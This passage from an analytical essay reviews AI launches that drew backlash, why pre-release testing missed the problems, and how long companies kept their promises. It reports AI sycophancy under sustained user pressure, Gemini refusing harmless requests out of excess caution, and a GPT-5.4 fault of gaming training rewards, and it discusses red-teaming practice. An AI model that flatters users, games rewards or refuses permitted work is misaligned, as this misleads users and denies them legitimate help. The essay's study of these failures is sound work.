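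Test conversations are also much shorter than many real ones. Many sycophancy tests use a single message containing an obvious error, or a fixed script. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) instead used a language model to play the user. It sent five messages in each of 500 scenarios, adapting to the replies by insisting, citing personal experience or asking again. Another model judged whether the chatbot had held to the evidence and, separately, whether it had acknowledged the user's feelings. The eight chatbots tested either gave way under sustained pressure or, when instructed to put accuracy first, became cold and dismissive.

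These results do not show how often chatbots fail in ordinary use, because the researchers picked scenarios that had already caused another model to fail. Even the five-message conversations were only a third of the length at which Microsoft noticed trouble with Bing. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models often flattered people more when given past conversations or a stored profile of the user, so tests that start from an empty chat may underestimate the problem among real users.

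### The wrong default or the wrong place

Some of the other launches upset people even when each output was harmless. A filter has no reason to block a birthday invitation with a stranger's face on it or a screenshot of a family's chat about a wedding outfit. A tester who examines outputs one at a time would approve both and miss the objection, which is that the people involved never agreed.

Microsoft could have discovered through technical testing, as Kevin Beaumont did, that other programs could read Recall's database. But deciding whether to turn Recall on by default required a judgement about what buyers and the people who write to them would accept, which technical testing could not provide. Meta had to make a similar judgement about Instagram accounts, and OpenAI about film characters.

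The problem was that Google put the image tool in Google Earth, so more testing of the image model would have revealed little. Google needed to ask what people use Google Earth for, and investigators who use it as evidence could have told the company quickly.

### Gemini's images of people

A company can also cause a new problem while fixing an old one. In February 2024 Google added image generation to the Gemini app, and three weeks later it paused the creation of pictures of people. Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

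Google had tuned the feature to avoid problems it had seen with earlier image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. It also wanted the people in its pictures to vary because, Raghavan wrote, someone who asks for a picture of football players probably does not want people of only one ethnicity. But the tuning did not account for requests where variety was plainly wrong, such as those for people in a particular historical setting, so some pictures were inaccurate. Over time the model had also become more cautious than Google intended, and it refused some harmless requests.

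Google had apparently checked that the correction worked in cases that needed it, but had not checked enough of the other cases. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned, but would not promise that Gemini would never again produce something embarrassing or offensive. Google began restoring pictures of people in late August 2024, about six months after the pause, starting with paying English-language users.

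OpenAI had a milder version of the same experience in 2025. It trained GPT-5 to flatter people less, then had to make it warmer after users complained.

### Why testing before release misses these problems

Red-teamers try to find such faults by thinking of what could go wrong. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people who did this work in China or were close to it, including company staff, contractors and university researchers. Testing often came after a product was finished and just before its release. Few of the testers drew on research with users, and they were vague about whom they were protecting. One named teenagers, and another "only consumers" of the company's shopping platform. A third said managers were furious and ordered his team to stop its attacks because they wanted the defending team to win.

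This group of testers is small, more than half of them had been doing the work for less than a year, and most of the companies in these cases are American. But late testing would help explain why design faults survive. A week before a launch, a company can still block a bad reply, but if a tester says the whole feature should be opt-in, the company would have to give up much of what it is about to announce.

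Experienced teams also report difficulties. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which describes work at Microsoft, concludes that "responsible AI" harms are "pervasive but difficult to measure". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the field has not agreed on what red-teaming should cover or how to judge it, raising the concern that it is sometimes done more for show than for safety.

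One remedy is to involve more people. *Reality Check* (2025) describes public red-teaming, where members of the public test a system under controlled conditions. This brings in people with different backgrounds, but only as users of the system. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) explores a way to give the people depicted more say, by having community members help write the criteria that software uses to score the images. It cautions that taking part may bring them no immediate benefit, such as better images in a released product. Companies can also ignore the objections they collect.

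Companies also rely heavily on A/B tests. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The platforms' tests typically last between three days and three months, although the companies care most about longer-term results. Short tests usually point in the right direction. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

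The exceptions include changes to the quality of content. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its usual protections against clickbait and similar material. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Sigerson and colleagues think companies may have similar trouble predicting the long-term effects of changes to a chatbot. Flattery could plausibly work like clickbait, pleasing people at first and losing its appeal later, though nobody has shown this with a two-year test.

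A company's measure of success can reward or hide problems. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot whose developers run an A/B test for every update and treat rising engagement as the main sign of success. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments said they would return more readily to a chatbot that took their side. If people do behave this way, such tests will tend to favour flattery. People also change what they ask as they learn how a model responds, according to *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), and an average across all requests can hide a decline in performance on one important kind.

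A longer A/B test with better measures might have caught GPT-4o's flattery, but it would not have detected harm to third parties, because A/B tests record only the people using the product. When a user edits a woman's photograph, for example, the test records the user's engagement but not the effect on her.

OpenAI has since tried a more realistic method. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, replaced the last reply with one written by the new model, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies. When a kind of misbehaviour became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test uses prompts that had caused trouble before and covers only categories of banned content,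 such as sexual material. For changes of that size in those categories, the new method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time and the usual test 54%.

For GPT-5.4, the forecasts of how often each fault would occur were no better overall than assuming that every fault would stay as common as in the previous model. One fault, a way of gaming the training rewards, was 21 times more common than predicted. The method also needs old conversations to replay. OpenAI could use it on an update like the one in April 2025, but it had no past traffic for a new video app, and Meta had none for tagging strangers.

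Even a relevant test may not describe the product people use. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the public chat versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the same companies' developer versions, which researchers normally test. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average in the developer versions. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4.

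### Three meanings of "blind spot"

OpenAI wrote that its expert testers had been picking up on "a blind spot in our other evals and metrics". The phrase fits a problem that a company failed to see better than one it saw and expected to resolve itself. Google in 2024, OpenAI in 2025 and Meta in 2026 all wrote that they had "missed the mark", which leaves open how much they had known. A company may not have known about a problem, may have known but misjudged how people would react, or may have expected the reaction and accepted it.

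Gemini's mistaken pictures are the clearest example of a company failing to foresee a problem, since Google had no reason to want them. ByteDance was probably also surprised that Seedance could produce Pan Tianhong's voice from his photograph, because it removed the feature so quickly. Bing is a less clear case because Deepa Gupta had complained on Microsoft's own forum, though the people in charge may not have read her complaint.

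Duplex is the best example of a company foreseeing a problem but misjudging the reaction, since Google's staff had probably discussed disclosure before the demo. Google Earth is a similar case. The watermarks, topic filter and ban on downloads show that Google expected forgeries, but it seems to have thought these protections would be enough, or that people would think they were.

Meta had a setting for people who did not want strangers to use their Instagram photographs, and Microsoft let buyers turn Recall off during setup. These opt-outs also show that the companies expected some objections, though perhaps only a few.

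OpenAI may have misjudged the reaction to its rule on characters in Sora 2, or it may have expected the reaction and accepted it. Altman acknowledged that the company had discussed the matter before launch, and his later comments suggest misjudgement. But two unnamed people familiar with the matter told Lee and Masunaga, in *Hollywood-AI battle heats up, as OpenAI and studios clash over copyrights*, that OpenAI had warned some studios and talent agencies before the launch that they would have to opt out. If so, OpenAI launched with the rule after talking to the companies that later objected.

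The same two people said that actors, too, would appear unless they opted out. OpenAI disputes this and says it always meant to give public figures control over their likenesses. The system card published on launch day supports the company on that point, since it describes blocking real people who had not consented, but it provides no similar support on characters.

The GPT-4o update is harder to classify as a failure of foresight. OpenAI knowingly took a risk by releasing the new version despite testers' unease, but neither it nor the testers had identified sycophancy as the problem.

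Grok is the strongest case of a company knowing about a misuse and accepting it. Months before xAI made image editing easier, reporters had described people using Grok to undress women in photos. xAI must have known about this use, though it may not have expected the scale of the scandal or the response from governments.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company misjudged people's reactions or accepted the harm, because it may retreat within days in either case. The difference still matters for prevention. More testing helps a company that does not know about a problem. A company that misjudges people's reactions needs to ask the people affected, early enough to change the design. A company that has accepted the harm will change only if the harm becomes more expensive, for example through lawsuits, fines or lost customers.

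### The case for releasing early

Technology companies' claim that they cannot learn everything in advance is a serious defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports this claim, finding that testing before release cannot anticipate every failure and that some harms may appear only once people are using a system. Three months after launching Bing's chatbot, Microsoft (2023) credited the public preview with enabling it to open Bing to more users.

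Recall is the best evidence for this view, although Microsoft did not intend it to be. Outsiders exposed the unprotected database before the laptops went on sale. If Microsoft had kept the code secret until then, criminals could have found the same flaw on computers full of private records.

The case for learning from a public release is weaker when the release is large. Microsoft called the new Bing a limited preview, but it had testers in more than 169 countries within about a week. Sora's audience did not stay small either, even though OpenAI used invitations. A company could learn from a few hundred people that users will make videos of SpongeBob.

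Companies also learn little from releasing early if they ignore what others have already learned. ByteDance and Meta could both have learned from Sora before launching Seedance and Muse Image. Ortutay and O'Brien (2025), in *OpenAI accused of ‘consistent and dangerous pattern’ rushing product to market*, reported an accusation that OpenAI repeatedly released products without the guardrails they needed. Competition gives companies a reason to describe rushed releases as a way of learning.

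The strongest objection concerns who is harmed while a company learns. Bing's testers had joined a waitlist and could close the window when the chatbot became strange, but the women in Grok's pictures had not signed up to help improve a product. xAI could change its filters afterwards, but it could not recover the pictures that people had already saved.

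## How long the commitments lasted

The lessons a company learns from a bad launch help the public only while the company acts on them. For each case, the table shows the number of days between the launch and the company's first announced change, what the company promised, and the status of that promise in early December 2026.

| Case | Launch and first change | Days | Promise | State in December 2026 |
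|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplex | 8 and 10 May 2018 | 2 | "we'll make sure the system is appropriately identified" | Kept, after doubtful early calls; EU law has also required disclosure since August 2026 |
| Bing | 7 and 17 February 2023 | 10 | At most five turns per session and 50 per day | Loosened from the fourth day |
| Gemini's pictures of people | February 2024 | about 21 | Extensive testing before the feature returned | Over: the feature began returning in August 2024 |
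| Sky | 13 and 19 May 2024 | 6 | To pause the voice | Kept; no sign of Sky since |
| Recall | 20 May and 7 June 2024 | 18 | Off unless the user turns it on | Kept |
| GPT-4o update | 25 and 29 April 2025 | 4 | To block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B results look good | Mixed, and hard to check |
| GPT-4o's removal | 7 and 8 August 2025 | 1 | "plenty of notice" before any retirement | Loosely kept: 15 days' notice, then retirement |
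| Sora 2, characters | 30 September and 3 October 2025 | 3 | Control "similar to the opt-in model for likeness" | Moot: OpenAI closed Sora |
| Sora 2, likenesses | 30 September and 20 October 2025 | 20 | Stronger guardrails and fast answers to complaints | Moot: OpenAI closed Sora |
| Grok's image editing | 25 December 2025 and 9 January 2026 | about 15 | From 14 January, no editing of real people into revealing clothes | Incomplete; an EU ban on "nudification" tools now applies |
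| Seedance 2.0 | 7 and 10 February 2026 | 3 | To suspend turning a photograph into a voice | Apparently still suspended |
| Muse Image | 7 and 10 July 2026 | 3 | Tagging strangers is "no longer available" | Kept |
| Google Earth | 30 and 31 July 2026 | 1 | To withdraw the tool while Google builds stronger guardrails | Still withdrawn; no new guardrails announced |

Grok's count is approximate because the new editing feature arrived in late December. The count starts on 25 December, when the earliest study of the pictures begins.

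None of these companies announced that it was abandoning a commitment. Microsoft raised Bing's cap, as it had said it would, and OpenAI closed the app covered by its Sora promises. xAI kept its rule in place, but its filters still let some of the banned pictures through.

### Fast answers and lasting ones

Google took two days to respond to criticism of Duplex, and its automated callers still identify themselves more than eight years later. OpenAI responded within a day to users who wanted GPT-4o back, but the model left ChatGPT 189 days after Altman said it would return. Microsoft took 18 days to decide that Recall would be off by default, longer than most companies in the table took to respond, and the default has not changed since. Microsoft also took ten days to cap Bing's conversations, then began loosening the cap four days later.

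A company's fast response to public reaction mostly shows that acting was easy. Google only had to issue a statement, and ByteDance could switch off one feature. How long a commitment lasts depends on what the company wants from the product months later, when fewer people are paying attention.

The speed of a company's response matters more for how much harm occurs before it acts than for how long its commitments last. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days before xAI first limited its image tools.

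The newest promises may also look stronger than they are. Meta's withdrawal was 148 days old on 5 December 2026. At that age, Google's and Microsoft's promises had not really been tested, because Google had not yet offered Duplex to phone buyers in October 2018, and Microsoft's testers had not yet received the new Recall. Meta's promise is easier to check, since anyone can see whether the tagging feature is there, but the company may not be tempted to restore it until it has another image product to launch.

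### What a law adds

Legal limits can last long after the public has lost interest. In March 2019 Google was extending Duplex to more phones but left out seven states: Indiana, Kentucky, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana, Nebraska and Texas. A spokesperson told Fortune (2019) that the company wanted to "carefully respect local/state laws". Google has since changed the product's name and software, but its help page for businesses still excludes five of the seven states, all but Kentucky and Texas, from automated booking calls. Google doesn't explain the exclusions on the page, so the link to state law rests on the 2019 statement.

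The main argument against relying on law is that it is slow. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, including chatbots, predictive policing software and programs that set people's hours of home care. They built a timeline of each campaign from news reports, court documents and other public sources. In 24 cases an organisation had stopped using the system in at least one place. Most stopped by choice, but when a court or government agency forced them to stop, it took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose care an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement. New laws that banned a particular use took far less time.

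The researchers chose cases partly for variety and good documentation, so 24 out of 40 is not a success rate. But the finding about delay fits Grok, where none of the largest investigations had produced a penalty after eleven months. Laws also cover only what their drafters had in mind. The EU's labelling rules, for example, do not require anyone to ask permission from the person in a picture. Google's promise, the longest-lasting in the table, has never depended on a law requiring disclosure on its American calls.

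### Opponents with staff and lawyers

Actors' unions and studio associations still exist after news coverage fades, and their members have money at stake. OpenAI negotiated its statement on likenesses with SAG-AFTRA and talent agencies. ByteDance signed an agreement with the Motion Picture Association six months after the association's complaint. Lindsay (2026) reported in *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash* that CAA and SAG-AFTRA were also among the critics of Meta's tagging feature before the company withdrew it.

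*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) analysed boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005. Boycotts drew more national press coverage when a formal organisation ran them, when they included demonstrations and when celebrities endorsed them. None of these factors made the target's share price fall further. Organisation seems to work through the company's reputation, and Hollywood's influence over AI companies that hope to license its characters may work the same way.

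Google and Microsoft made two of the best-kept promises, on Duplex and Recall, without facing an organised opponent. Duplex's best-known critics were a sociologist and an entrepreneur, and Recall's was a security researcher with a blog. Organised groups also bargain for their own members. The studios' agreement with ByteDance, for instance, covers films but not people's voices. The actors' union could not keep OpenAI's promise to Bryan Cranston in force because the app it covered no longer exists.

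### What the promise costs

Many of the promises that lasted required only small changes. Google added a sentence to each call, and OpenAI stopped using one of its five voices and soon introduced five more. Meta gave up tagging but kept the rest of Muse Image. Similarly, Johnson and colleagues found that organisations dropped stand-alone products such as chatbots much more easily than algorithms that other parts of a bureaucracy depended on.

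The burden of keeping a commitment does not fully explain how long it lasted, though. Disclosure can put people off, as the sales experiment by Luo and colleagues and the businesses that hung up on Meta's assistant suggest, but Google has kept disclosing. Redesigning Recall took Microsoft most of a year, and the company has still kept it off by default.

Outsiders also rarely know how hard a promise is for a company to keep. Saying that a company kept a promise because it was easy is circular if the only evidence that it was easy is that the company kept it.

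### Whether outsiders can check

The best evidence on outside checks comes from software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In 2018 the Gender Shades study, led by Joy Buolamwini, published error rates for products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. All three did worst on darker-skinned women. Within seven months all three companies had released new versions, which improved most for this group. IBM's accuracy for darker-skinned women rose from 65.3% to 83.5%, according to Biometric Update, so its error rate roughly halved.

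The follow-up study also tested two companies that the first had left out. Amazon's software misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%. Publishing a company's name and score seems to have led it to improve, while rivals without published scores lagged behind.

The improvement was also narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) found that the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups in guessing gender was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, which had since faced a public audit. The gap for another supplier, Clarifai, was 19.1 points. But the study also found large gaps on other tasks, and suggested that audits may lead companies to fix only what the auditors measured. ByteDance's filters may follow the same pattern, since in one test they blocked Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt, the two faces in the most famous clip.

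These results probably overstate how much checking can help in disputes over AI launches. IBM gave up nothing by reducing its face classifier's errors, since that made it a better product, but a company that asks people for consent loses the pictures of everyone who refuses. Reporters repeatedly tested Grok in 2026, and it kept producing sexualised images of real people for months.

Outsiders also need a promise that is public and precise. Johnson and colleagues describe a Zoom user whose complaint that virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin spread widely on Twitter. Zoom invited him to a private call, and he left convinced it was serious, but nobody else learned what it had committed to.

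Google said only that its Duplex system would be "appropriately identified", a weaker promise than the Irish News headline *Google's AI phone calling software will not pretend to be human* (2018) suggested. When a Duplex caller that autumn mentioned Google and a recording but not automation, The Verge's *Google is being vague with disclosure in early real-world Duplex calls* (2018) called the disclosure vague, but Google's wording made it hard to call it a breach. Recall's promise, that the feature would be off on new laptops, is much easier to check.

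### How promises wear away

Some of the promises were meant to be temporary. Microsoft planned to raise the cap on Bing's conversations, and Google paused Gemini's pictures of people until it had a better version. Google's wording on Google Earth suggests that measure was temporary too. A company can lift such a restriction without breaking its promise, and the public then has to judge whether the replacement is good enough. But a pause can also become permanent if nobody at the company needs the feature back, as OpenAI's pause of Sky apparently has.

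A new name can also weaken a promise. Johnson and colleagues cite PredPol, which sold software for predicting where crime would happen. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software, the company renamed itself Geolitica. In 2023 another police supplier, SoundThinking, acquired Geolitica's intellectual property, and SoundThinking still maintains versions of the software. Microsoft's Context Vault raises a milder version of this problem because it may not keep all processing on the device, as Recall does.

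Google's promise to disclose that Duplex calls are automated, however, outlasted the original system. *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the calling system now runs entirely on Gemini 4 models. Google used to train a separate dialogue model for each kind of call, but now a user can describe almost any errand in ordinary language. The calls still open by saying that they are automated, so Google must have chosen to keep the disclosure. It could do so because the promise was about what the person answering hears, and any new system can give the same notice, whereas some of Sora's protections, such as the list of videos that included a person's cameo, existed only inside the app.

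Competition is the hardest influence to find in the record. No company in these cases said that it had dropped a promise because of a rival. ByteDance began releasing Seedance abroad within two days of OpenAI's announcement that Sora would close, so people frustrated by OpenAI's filters soon had an alternative. But competition can also encourage restraint. Disney signed with OpenAI only after OpenAI had promised rightsholders more control, and a start-up that wants studios as customers has the same incentive to offer it.

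### Three disputes about consent in ten months

Three disputes over consent help show whether one company's reversal became a product norm for the others. OpenAI launched Sora 2, ByteDance followed with Seedance 2.0, and Meta launched Muse Image 280 days after Sora 2. Each company began to back down three days after its launch.

By July, the critics treated consent as a norm. SAG-AFTRA demanded a clear opt-in from Meta, which had never promised one. But *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash* (Stan, 2026) reported that Meta's feature included public accounts by default, so Meta had started with a weaker rule than OpenAI's rule for living people.

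The norm therefore seems to influence companies only after a launch. Critics can point to what another company conceded, which makes a refusal harder to defend, but the threat of criticism did not change what ByteDance and Meta released. The concessions became more complete. OpenAI promised new controls "soon", ByteDance suspended one feature at once, and Meta removed its feature. This may be due more to differences between the products than to companies learning from earlier cases, since Meta could drop tagging and still have an image generator to sell.

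Companies seem to learn mainly from their own embarrassments. OpenAI was careful with faces and voices in Sora, probably because of the controversy over its Sky voice, but it was careless with cartoon characters, which had not yet caused it as much trouble. The companies that Gender Shades left out also improved more slowly than those it had named. Even a company's own embarrassment doesn't always prevent another, since Google had to withdraw an image feature in 2024 and another in 2026.

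Three disputes cannot prove that the norm failed everywhere, and Meta may have been the exception. A company that made its own product opt-in after reading about Sora would have had no scandal, so it would not appear among these cases.

EU legislators have made two of the promises in the table binding on whole groups of companies. The rule that a machine must disclose what it is took more than eight years from Google's promise, and the ban on tools that undress people in pictures took less than a year from the Grok scandal.

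### The same promises at 16 companies

Formal promises do not make companies behave alike either. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had accepted eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more that September and Apple in July 2024. ByteDance and xAI were not among them.

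The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models before release or offered rewards for reporting faults. They looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, 480 judgements in all. They agreed on 75.6% of them and settled the others in discussion with their colleagues.

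On average, the companies met 53.3% of the indicators. OpenAI met 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Meta met 66.7% and Apple 13.3%. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspected that the commitments fitted the first group's existing practices better.

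The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The lower figure must be closer to the true average, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five met all three indicators. Even if each of those five had met two, the average would be only 20.8%.

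A zero in the study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. The scores describe one moment, so they cannot show whether a practice lasted, and a high score does not show that a measure works. Google got the maximum score for marking AI-generated content, but 19 months later its own tool found no watermark in Henk van Ess's fake satellite pictures.

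A high score also did not mean fewer scandals. OpenAI scored highest but accounts for more of the disputes in the table than any other company, which may partly reflect how many people use its products. One of the few indicators it missed was reporting its models' limitations, and its release notes for early 2026 also left them out.

The researchers' criticism of how commitments were worded applies best to these cases. They found it hard to say what would count as "protecting children" or "advancing privacy", and recommended commitments that are specific, fit the company making them and let the public verify them. Microsoft's promise to leave Recall off by default meets all three conditions, while ByteDance's promise to "strengthen current safeguards" is neither specific nor easy to verify.

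### How often protest wins a concession

Nearly every case in the table ended with the company making some concession, which is unusual. In a study published in 2008, Brayden King, a professor at Northwestern University, examined boycotts of large American companies that five newspapers had reported between 1990 and 2005. NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think* quotes King's business school as saying that 53 of 144 firms (37%) conceded, while a summary by the Scholars Strategy Network gives 25%. By either figure, most of the firms did not concede. The rate for all protest is probably lower, because the sample left out boycotts too obscure for those newspapers to report.

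King found that firms were most likely to concede when a boycott drew heavy media coverage, especially if their reputation had recently declined. According to the Kellogg School of Management, in his analysis of 133 boycotts the target's shares fell by an average of 0.5% after the announcement and, if the boycott lasted, by 0.7% for each day of national coverage ($7 billion for a company worth $1 trillion). Few of the AI critics asked people to stop buying, so these figures do not transfer directly, but they help explain why managers want a bad story to end quickly. That gives a company a reason to concede within days but little reason to keep the concession once the coverage stops.

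Some firms try to end a controversy without conceding anything. McDonnell and King studied "prosocial claims", statements in which a boycotted firm advertises its good values without mentioning the protesters or their complaint. These claims dilute the criticism and let the firm carry on. Google's first reply about Google Earth, that it took misinformation seriously, was close to a prosocial claim, and the company withdrew the tool only when critics persisted.

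A small concession can also lead to larger ones. King and his co-authors followed 300 large American corporations between 1993 and 2009. According to Kellogg Insight, the companies activists targeted most often were the most likely to make first responses that led to broader reforms. The nearest parallel is Recall, which Microsoft first turned off by default, then made more secure by rebuilding its security; the company is now testing an app that saves only what the user puts in it. But those corporations faced shareholder resolutions and boycotts over many years, whereas most of the protests against AI launches died down within weeks of the first concession.
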